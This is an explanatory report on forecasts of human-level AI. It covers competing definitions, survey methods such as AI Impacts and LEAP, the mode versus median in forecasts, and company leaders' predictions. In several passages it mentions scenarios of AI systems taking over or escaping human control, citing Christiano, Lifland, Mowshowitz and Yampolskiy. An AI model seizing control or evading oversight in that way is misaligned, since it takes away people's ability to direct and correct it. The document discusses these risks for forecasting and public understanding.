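# Forecasts of human-level AI and what they assume about intelligence

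## What counts as human-level AI, and where the two camps stand

Human-level AI means artificial intelligence that matches people across the range of human abilities. Most people in the field call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they have never agreed on a definition. The idea goes back at least to Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. Researchers, company leaders and professional forecasters now publish dates for its arrival that range from next year to the next century. The dates differ partly because people disagree about the future, and partly because they forecast different events under one name or because readers pick a single number out of a forecast that contains several.

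### Reading a forecast

A careful forecaster divides 100% of probability among the years to come, keeping some for "never" if they think that possible. Suppose someone gives 15% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and 6% to 2031, and spreads the other 49% thinly over the rest of the century. The most likely single year, called the mode, is 2027. The cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2031, which is the median forecast, the date by which the forecaster thinks human-level AI is as likely as not to have arrived. The same person could therefore truthfully give either 2027 or 2031 as their forecast.

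Real forecasts often have the same lopsided shape. Eli Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would take over a leading company's coding by the middle of 2027, a 50% chance by the middle of 2032, and a 90% chance only by 2085. Five years separate the first two dates and more than fifty separate the last two. (Lifland's dates have since come forward a good deal.)

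Confusing the mode with the median has already produced misleading headlines. The group's scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, had AI taking over its own development in 2027, which the group thought the most likely year. Even then, the median forecast for AGI was 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, and 2031 for Lifland. That December the group released a new model, and several newspapers compared its output with the earlier most likely year of 2027. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, for example, reported that superintelligence had slipped from 2027 to 2034. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project objected that the newspapers had compared a mode with something closer to a median, and had also presented a run of the model with Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's opinion. Kokotajlo's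 median had moved later by roughly two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half, less than the headlines implied.

Most forecasts also carry a condition. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) applies only if there is no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, no deliberate slowdown by governments or companies, and no serious break in supply chains. The slowdown condition matters because some of the people who forecast early dates are campaigning for a slowdown. If they succeed and the date passes without human-level AI, their forecast will not have failed.

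A condition can hide in the arithmetic as well. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute questioned its standing panel of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel or LEAP. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Supposing that it does arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Anyone who repeats "experts say 2050" has dropped the supposition. Put the missing 20% back and the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the even-odds date slides to about 2057. (Medians of separate answers do not multiply quite this neatly, so the second figure is rough.)

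### The thresholds

A forecast date for human-level AI means little unless the forecaster defines the term. The largest surveys of AI researchers use two thresholds, high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers about these thresholds in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. LEAP has its own definition of AGI, and the AI Futures Project uses three milestones. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, co-founders of Google DeepMind, each have their own definition.

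| Threshold | Test | Physical work counts? | Price condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than people |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than people |
| LEAP's AGI | A system on the market outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | At most five times the human cost |
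| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | No | None stated |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would choose the AI over a team of the best human researchers working without AI | No | None stated |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | None stated |
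| Legg's "Minimal AGI" | An AI can do the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do | No | None stated |
| Hassabis's AGI | An AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | No | None stated |

The first two rows look nearly equivalent. If anything, HLMI should be harder to reach, since an occupation is a set of tasks and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Yet in the latest round of the researcher survey, the median date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, a gap of 56 years, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The surveyors say it is unclear why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and question format may explain some of it.

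LEAP's definition requires the AI to meet the human standard in every mainly non-physical occupation, but allows it to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each. The standard is fixed at 2025 performance, so it doesn't rise as people get better at their jobs with AI's help. The panelists forecast when more than half of them will agree that such a system exists.

AC and SAR concern only one industry, so they are not human-level AI in the broad sense. Forecasters watch them because they expect an AI that can do AI research to develop the remaining capabilities, in a feedback loop called an intelligence explosion. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that SAR would probably arrive during 2027, but gave TED-AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Neither forecast is about HLMI, which would also require machines that can do physical work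 such as laying bricks.

All of these tests concern what AI can do, but some people use "timelines" to mean the time until some other event. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, lists several such events, including the first large effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover by AI, and the death of everyone.

Companies add their own definitions. Google DeepMind has described AGI as a system that outperforms all humans on certain cognitive tests, while Huawei holds that AI will need a body to reach AGI, according to Lrytas' *DI mokslininkai skeptiškai vertina tai, kad šiuolaikiniai modeliai padės sukurti bendrąjį dirbtinį* (2025), a Lithuanian news article. The same article cites a report that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI has a model that can generate $100 billion in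 profit, a criterion an accountant could check.

A system might prove major theorems and write most of its maker's code, yet be unable to clean a kitchen and fail some visual puzzles that nearly everyone finds easy. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. Being unable to clean a kitchen is enough to keep the system short of HLMI and FAOL, but both describe machines in general, so a cleaning robot from another company could fill the gap. For LEAP's panel, cleaning is irrelevant. The trouble with visual puzzles would matter if the same weakness spoiled more than a tenth of the work in even one desk occupation, such as drafting building plans, and the running costs would matter too. Whether the system is an Automated Coder depends on what the engineers still do. They may still write a small part of the code that the rest depends on, in which case the company would keep them. Proving theorems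 is weak evidence that the system is a SAR, because an AI researcher has to judge which experiments are worth running, a skill the AI Futures Project calls research taste.

Whether the system counts as TED-AI depends on how a forecaster reads the word "virtually". One who sees the puzzles as an isolated gap could count the system if it matched experts elsewhere, but one who sees a general weakness in spatial reasoning could not. Legg's threshold is lower in most respects, since it requires the abilities of typical people rather than experts. But the system fails it more clearly, because it covers what people can "typically" do and nearly everyone can do the puzzles. The system fails Hassabis's threshold for the same reason. It does better by the standard of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes his description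 of "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and able to prove unsolved theorems. A system that is brilliant at mathematics already meets part of that standard, even if it cannot do the puzzles.

### Whether AGI is already here

The imagined system would probably pass one standard outright. In a comment in *Nature* in early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy and linguistics to machine learning, argued that current large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, already have general intelligence. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they reason that general intelligence requires breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within them). They say it does not require perfection, mastery of everything, a humanlike way of working or superhuman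 ability, because no individual person has all of these and we still call people intelligent.

The four then sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy. In a study from March 2025, people judged the model GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time in a Turing test. The second tier is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans manage. Chen and colleagues argue that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would hold machines to a higher standard than people. They respond to the objection that models invent facts by noting that human memory does so too. They respond to the objection that models have no body by pointing out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost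 entirely through text and synthesized speech.

Several philosophers objected within days, many of them in the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin argues that good output does not prove intelligence, since a gigantic look-up table could in principle give the same answers without any thought. We credit other people with intelligence partly because we know that they work roughly as we do. In *AI and the human mind* (2026), published in *Nature* itself, Alfredo Vannacci makes the related argument that we have no rival explanation for human cognitive behavior, but we do have one for language models, namely the statistical training that built them. To establish AGI, Vannacci would want behavior that the known mechanism cannot fully explain.

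That sets a test no computer could pass, because a computer's behavior can always be fully explained by its mechanism, whether or not anyone can follow the explanation. Maudlin's point is better, but it doesn't affect the forecasts. Every threshold in the table concerns what gets done and, in some cases, at what price. A look-up table that did all human work better and more cheaply would count as HLMI, and the economic and political consequences would be much the same.

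Daniel Story's objection is more damaging here. Chen and colleagues begin from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. Yet they dismiss the demand for a body as human-centered bias when critics point to tasks that involve moving and handling things. Story objects that their own definition is human-centered. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog essay, finds a similar shift in the comment, from "general intelligence" to the technical-sounding term AGI. A system may well be intelligent in a general way, as a clever person is, without being able to do nearly everything that people can do. Chen and colleagues have a good case for general intelligence in this sense, but the forecasters in the table are asking about something closer to the full range of human abilities. A person can therefore agree with the *Nature* comment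 and still put HLMI decades away.

A minority of researchers share the view that AGI has arrived. The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 people who had written AI papers online between October 1 and 9, 2026, and 22.3% said that AGI exists, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, while 3.9% thought it impossible. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Performing a wide range of tasks is a much easier test than performing every task, which probably accounts for some of the 22.3%.

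The figure amounts to only 23 people, so even if Cybernews had drawn its respondents at random, the true share could lie anywhere from about 14% to 30%. Two thirds of the respondents thought AGI was already here or at most five years off, yet 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of the sample must hold both views, perhaps because they expect the breakthrough soon. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the same poll, takes the belief that AGI already exists as a sign that researchers still disagree about what the term means.

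### Soon or late, good or bad

Calling people in this debate optimists or pessimists, as newspapers often do, confuses the question of when human-level AI will come with whether it will be good. Lifland and colleagues call Kokotajlo "the most bullish of us", meaning that he has tended to expect the milestones earliest. But his comment on the November forecast, which thezvi reproduces, was "I am scared, sad, and angry."

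Kokotajlo and Lifland expect human-level AI soon and are worried. Lifland fears that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), holds a similar view. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano predicts very rapid progress, with a possible takeover by AIs in six to twelve months, and wants a pause.

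Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also expects an intelligence explosion and is hopeful about it. In a comment attached to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, Sutskever wrote that the benefits "will be enormous, from curing diseases to understanding the cosmos". That hope depends on people first building the tools to slow the riskiest work, which the statement asks the US government to support. On policy, Sutskever is therefore closer to Kokotajlo than one might expect of an optimist.

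Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, is the best-known person who expects human-level AI to arrive later and is hopeful about it. Fortune (March 2025) described most academics as sharing LeCun's doubts, and cited a survey in which more than three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. On risk, LeCun has argued that people will develop AI gradually and correct its faults as they go, and that personal AI assistants will screen out manipulative AI much as a spam filter screens email. A more recent example is LEAP's superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. In spring 2026 their median date for AGI was 2047, and 69.8% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Because that period ends at about the time they expect AGI, their optimism is mostly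 about the AI that comes before it.

It is harder to find examples of the fourth combination, later and worried. Fazl Barez, who researches AI safety at Oxford, comes nearest. He told The Independent early in 2026 that he did not accept the timeline in *AI 2027*, but that AI "could potentially be the last technology humanity ever builds" if nobody works out how to make it safe. He called the distance to that point an open question, so he rejected one early date without predicting a late one. People who foresee catastrophe only in the distant future may have less reason to talk to newspapers.

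The same person can also be both hopeful and worried about AI. Gizmodo reported that about 68% of researchers in the 2023 survey thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and that roughly half of that group gave human extinction a nonzero chance. Among the Cybernews respondents, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and nearly two thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk within five years.

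### What the camps disagree about

Mark Fisher and John Severini, who work on politics at Georgetown University, doubt that the disagreement over timing is really about technology. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), they divide the field into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who do not. Each camp has a strong form, which claims near certainty, and a weak form, which claims likelihood. Fisher and Severini trace the split to three questions that expertise in computer chips cannot settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and what shape technological progress takes in the long run.

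The two camps disagree about whether technological progress will keep accelerating. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams turned the doubling rate of coal extraction into a general law of acceleration, and he later predicted that progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025 or before. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in a more careful version, grants that every single technology grows fast and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but argues that each gives way to a steeper successor, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. A skeptic can look at the same computer chips and expect them to level off without a steeper successor. Measurements of the current curve won't settle this, because the disagreement is over what comes after it.

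Events since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025 suggest that measurement matters more than they allow. Lifland's median for SAR was about 2030 in the summer of 2026. It moved to 2027 in November, mainly because of one report by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, on how fast research at Anthropic was going. A forecast based only on a view of history would not have moved so far on one report. Mowshowitz thought forecasters like Lifland should have adjusted months earlier, because METR had mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about themselves. If he is right, much of the disagreement over dates is about whether to believe the companies.

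Temperament may matter more for the second question, whether the outcome will be good. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research did much to start the current boom, has said that the hopeful and the fearful differ in mood, and that his own worry comes from being "mildly depressed". The investor Marc Andreessen has called the worriers naive or self-interested, and the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres see a dangerous political ideology behind the enthusiasm. These remarks come from people involved in the dispute, and none is evidence of what separates the sides.

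The best evidence comes from *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026). The researchers used several language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, where many leading figures in AI have spoken at length. They broke each argument into premises and labeled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal claim or a value. Then they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which the two arguments were incompatible. On existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparable, they found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. Of the 9,182 pairs they compared, 82% directly contradicted each other.

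The two camps rarely disagree about current facts. In the paper's worked example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree on the present state of the technology, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace with each new danger, as they have in the past. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. But when the podcast's guests argued about AI companions, they differed much more over values and over what counts as genuine human connection.

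Koçak and colleagues studied only what the guests of one podcast were willing to say on air, so their study would miss a mood like Hinton's unless a guest expressed it as an argument. The models also had to infer at least one unstated premise in 76% of cases, although two human coders checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. Speakers nearly always stated their facts and forecasts but left out about 40% of their definitions, apparently because they thought these were obvious.

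## What researchers, forecasters, company leaders and the public predict

The longest record of what AI researchers predict comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. It has run much the same survey four times, each time writing to everyone it could reach who had recently published at leading AI conferences. Among other things, the survey asks when machines will reach high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, or full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation.

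| Answers collected | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues cover the rounds up to 2023 and give the 2022 round's date for HLMI as 2060 rather than 2059. The latest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026. The dates in the bottom row come from Portfolio (2026).

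Researchers' forecast date for HLMI hardly changed for six years. It then moved more than a decade earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier in the next round. In the later rounds, researchers gave later dates than before for 15 of the 18 specific tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, even as they gave earlier dates for HLMI. They do not seem to reach their date for "every task" by thinking through the individual tasks.

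### Who answers the researcher surveys

For the latest survey round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. A rate that low is normal for a long mailing list, but it would bias the results if the people who replied think differently from those who didn't.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes how the project tries to limit and measure bias from who chooses to respond. The invitation says only that the survey is about the future of AI progress, respondents are paid about $50 each, and in 2023 the staff looked up many people who had not replied to see how they differed. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner than others do. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented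 too, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

That second shortage probably makes the dates later too. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more skeptical of explosive growth than those at companies. Some of the difference may be habit. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, attributes university researchers' caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for overpromising and academics learned to discuss results and avoid predictions. The essay adds that they now struggle to name a concrete task that AI surely won't manage soon.

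The answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. All three problems bias the result in the same direction, so 2042 is probably later than the date the whole field, including company researchers, would have given in late 2026. Even the whole field's date might not be a good forecast, because, as Grace and colleagues point out, their respondents know AI research but may have no particular skill at forecasting.

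### How three answers become a curve

The dates in the table come from averaging researchers' forecasts and are not the answers of a typical researcher. AI Impacts asks half the respondents how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asks the other half for the chance of HLMI within fixed periods, for example 10, 20 and 40 years. The analysts then fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers. For every future year, they take the mean of the probabilities that these curves give for HLMI by that year. The headline date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

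Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much each of these steps matters. Replacing the gamma curves with curves that pass through all three of each respondent's points barely changed the group's result, even though the gamma curves fit some individual answers badly. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two points exactly but usually not three. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

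The averaging method matters more. Suppose three people give HLMI a 5%, a 10% and a 90% chance by 2040. The mean is 35%, while the median is only 10%. By 2080 the same people might give 40%, 95% and 99%, which puts the median (95%) well above the mean (78%). Adamczewski found this pattern on every question he plotted. A curve of medians starts lower and ends higher than a curve of means because outliers have little effect on the median. The two curves cross near the middle, so the choice between them changes the early and late dates but has little effect on the 50% date. Averaging the years themselves doesn't work, because a few enormous answers dominate the mean. In 2023 the mean answer to when FAOL would have a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

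The form of the question shifts the headline date much more than either choice does. In 2023, respondents who filled in years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who filled in probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts combines the two groups, so its date falls between their answers. Respondents also disagree far more than a single date can convey. When Adamczewski pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers, a quarter of the researchers gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

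### The gap between tasks and occupations

HLMI and FAOL describe almost the same event, yet researchers put them 56 years apart. The gap also appears in the raw answers, so the statistical analysis did not create it. In 2023, among respondents who gave years, the median time until a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap does not come from asking different kinds of people.

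The survey's wording doesn't support the popular explanation that FAOL takes longer because businesses have to adopt the machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But both definitions in the survey include instructions to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to leave out jobs like jury service where being human is the point. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction about adoption, but they could have ignored it for HLMI as well.

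Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption, which should make HLMI look closer. On the 2023 curves, HLMI has a 50% chance by 2047, while FAOL doesn't reach 20% until 2051. If machines can do every task, they can do every job, so the chance of FAOL by 2047 should be at least half the chance that science goes undisrupted until then. For the assumption to explain a FAOL chance below 20%, researchers would have to think major disruption by 2047 is at least 60% likely. That seems far too pessimistic for a group in which most people expect good outcomes from AI.

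The preceding questions are a more likely explanation. People in the FAOL group were first asked when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate when that would happen, so they had a specific, difficult job in mind when they reached the FAOL question. The HLMI group wasn't asked to name the hardest task. If this is the explanation, the FAOL date may be the more considered of the two, because those respondents had at least looked for an obstacle. But people are good at thinking of obstacles, and a list of familiar jobs may simply make the present feel more permanent. AI Impacts could test the explanation by asking both groups the same preliminary questions.

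Adamczewski proposes treating high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) as one question asked in two ways. Pooled with equal weight, the 2023 answers give a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling doesn't resolve the disagreement between the two sets of answers, but it does stop readers from choosing the set they prefer. Of 20 papers citing the 2023 survey that Adamczewski checked, six reported only the HLMI date, one reported both dates, and the rest reported neither. The claim that researchers expect human-level AI in the 2040s leaves out their FAOL answers.

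### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, repeatedly surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among the experts. LEAP's eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, so its answers are about sixteen months more recent than the latest from AI Impacts.

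The experts' forecast gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, but it assumes that AGI will arrive by 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Without that assumption, the 50% date moves to about 2057. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures put the conditional chance at 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line between them reaches 62.5% halfway between those years.

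This estimate is approximate, partly because it assumes a straight line but mainly because the 80% and the 2050 may come from different people. In a hypothetical panel of three, Ana is certain that AGI will come by 2100 and gives 2060 as her median date, Ben gives 80% and 2040, and Carla gives 50% and 2050. The group's medians are 80% and 2050, as in LEAP. But Ana reaches even odds in 2060, Ben in the 2040s and Carla only in 2100, so the middle date is 2060. The shortcut works if the people surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest. That is plausible, but only the individual answers could confirm it.

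The superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance by 2100, with a conditional median of 2047, slightly earlier than the experts. The median forecast for when an AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. If AI experts gave early dates because they are invested in the field, as people sometimes suspect, the superforecasters should have given later ones, since most of them have no such stake. However, superforecasters earned their name on questions that resolved within a few years at most, and nobody has a track record of forecasting technology thirty years ahead.

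LEAP has also drawn an objection about what its questions measure. Nobody can yet check whether AGI will exist in 2050, so the institute asks panelists to predict what the panel itself will say. It earlier asked what share of panelists would judge in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average expert answered 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, a critic who writes as titotal objected, and the institute reworded its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose that scenario.

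The difference is large. A forecaster who is sure that a quarter of the panel will always see rapid progress, whatever happens, would answer about 25% even if they gave the rapid scenario no chance. The AGI question is better, because forecasters estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. That is the probability of an event, but the event still depends on the panel's opinion. The panel could take years to recognize a system that meets the definition, or declare AGI early because everyone else has. Slow recognition seems the greater risk, given how philosophers and computer scientists responded to the claim that today's models qualify, and it would make LEAP's dates somewhat late as forecasts of the technology.

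A good part of the panel also seems to think AI could transform society without meeting the panel's definition of AGI, because it could still fail a tenth of the tasks in some office job. LEAP uses a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, level 9 is the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. Their forecasts imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (a quarter of 80%). The comparison is loose because the first figure is an average and the second is based on medians.

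### Doubts about the method, and forecasts from the crowd

Some surveys cover how AGI might be reached rather than when. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, ran the one that Fortune cited in 2025, and 76% of its 475 respondents doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. They weren't asked about timing, though skeptics often cite the result as support for long timelines. A respondent could expect scaling to fail and still think that someone will find a better method next year.

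In the small Cybernews poll from October 2026, 52.4% of respondents thought a fundamental breakthrough was necessary, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they were enough, Playtech reports. Doubt about current methods may have softened since the AAAI survey, but the two samples are too different, and the Cybernews one too small, for the comparison to be reliable.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a site where anyone can register predictions and build up a track record, have shifted faster than those of researchers. The site's median for general AI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. Other forecasts from the same years were later, including a median of 2043 from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by early 2026 prediction markets and models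 based on trends in computing power had central estimates in the 2030s.

Unlike survey respondents, Metaculus users can update their forecasts whenever they like, which keeps the median current. But they also choose which questions to answer, and those who choose to forecast AGI are likely to think it is close. Their track records on other questions don't correct for that. This self-selection may partly explain why LEAP's superforecasters, whom the institute recruited and asked, gave a date more than fifteen years later, though LEAP's demanding definition must also account for some of the difference.

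### Company leaders

The people who run AI companies give the earliest dates. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". On November 25 Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in May Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028 at 60%. In September Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, hinted that the company's new Astra model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

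Legg's and LEAP's dates are more than twenty years apart, but they are for different milestones. Legg's test is whether a machine can do what typical people can do, while LEAP's is whether it can do what highly skilled professionals can do, within a price limit. Someone could accept Legg's date and still expect LEAP's milestone to take another decade, if the last occupations proved hard to automate or the machines were expensive. Clark's system might need no skill outside AI research. But different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. Hassabis expects AGI before 2030, even though his test is not an easy one. Portfolio also notes that LEAP's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading companies do.

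Company leaders know things that others don't, because they see models months before the public does and know how much of their own research AI already carries out. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, a change that academics surveyed in December 2024 could not have known about.

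Company leaders also have reasons to believe that AGI is close and to say so. Their companies need investors and recruits, and Brockman's hint came in the same week as a product launch. Selection matters at least as much as these incentives, because someone who thought AGI was fifty years away would have been unlikely to found a company to build it. Even honest founders will therefore tend to give early dates.

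It has become harder to dismiss company leaders' forecasts merely as marketing. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told staff he was open to slowing the company's development, and Amodei publicly called for a slowdown. Kommersant's *Politico* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety questions. A warning can advertise a product's power, but delaying a share sale is expensive, so the leaders probably believe the dates they give. Whether they are right depends on the evidence they have, and outsiders can check only part of it.

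### Good or bad effects

Survey respondents also said whether they expect the results to be good. The questions vary in period and wording, so the shares in the table below are not strictly comparable between surveys.

| Survey | Question | Specialists who expect good effects | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, spring 2026 | Effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters | 42.0% |
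| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Effect on the US over 20 years | 56% of experts | 17% |
| *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, 2026 | Long-term effect | 33% of practitioners | 10% |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | Long-term effect on humanity | 48.5% of researchers | Not asked |

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares its own results with Pew's and finds that people who work on AI are more hopeful than the public in both. LEAP found the same pattern. LEAP and Pew asked almost the same question and got almost the same answer from experts, but the hopeful share of the public was two and a half times as large in LEAP. Americans are unlikely to have become that much more hopeful in a year. The difference more probably comes from who took part and which answers they could choose, and it is a reason to distrust any single figure for public opinion.

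The averages also don't show how worried many specialists are. In the December 2024 round, AI Impacts asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question, 26% of researchers gave at least a 25% chance. Researchers have also become somewhat less hopeful. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 the median researcher gave HLMI a 20% chance of "extremely good" long-run results. In 2022 and 2023, the median was 10%.

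These numbers have attracted more criticism than the dates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the 2023 round after a week of headlines about a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. A common complaint is that worried people are more likely to respond to the survey. AI Impacts has a good answer, which is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else, so worried respondents did not produce the result. But the match also suggests that the estimate may have little to do with how much people have studied the question. Many people also write 5% when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out.

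In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, 88 superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100, while the AI experts gave 3%. The question left out loss of power and stopped at 2100, so both figures should be lower than those from AI Impacts. The eightfold difference between the two groups is harder to explain, because they answered the same question. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, and human extinction has never happened. This approach works well for elections. It may work badly for a technology with no precedent, or the experts may be wrong to neglect it.

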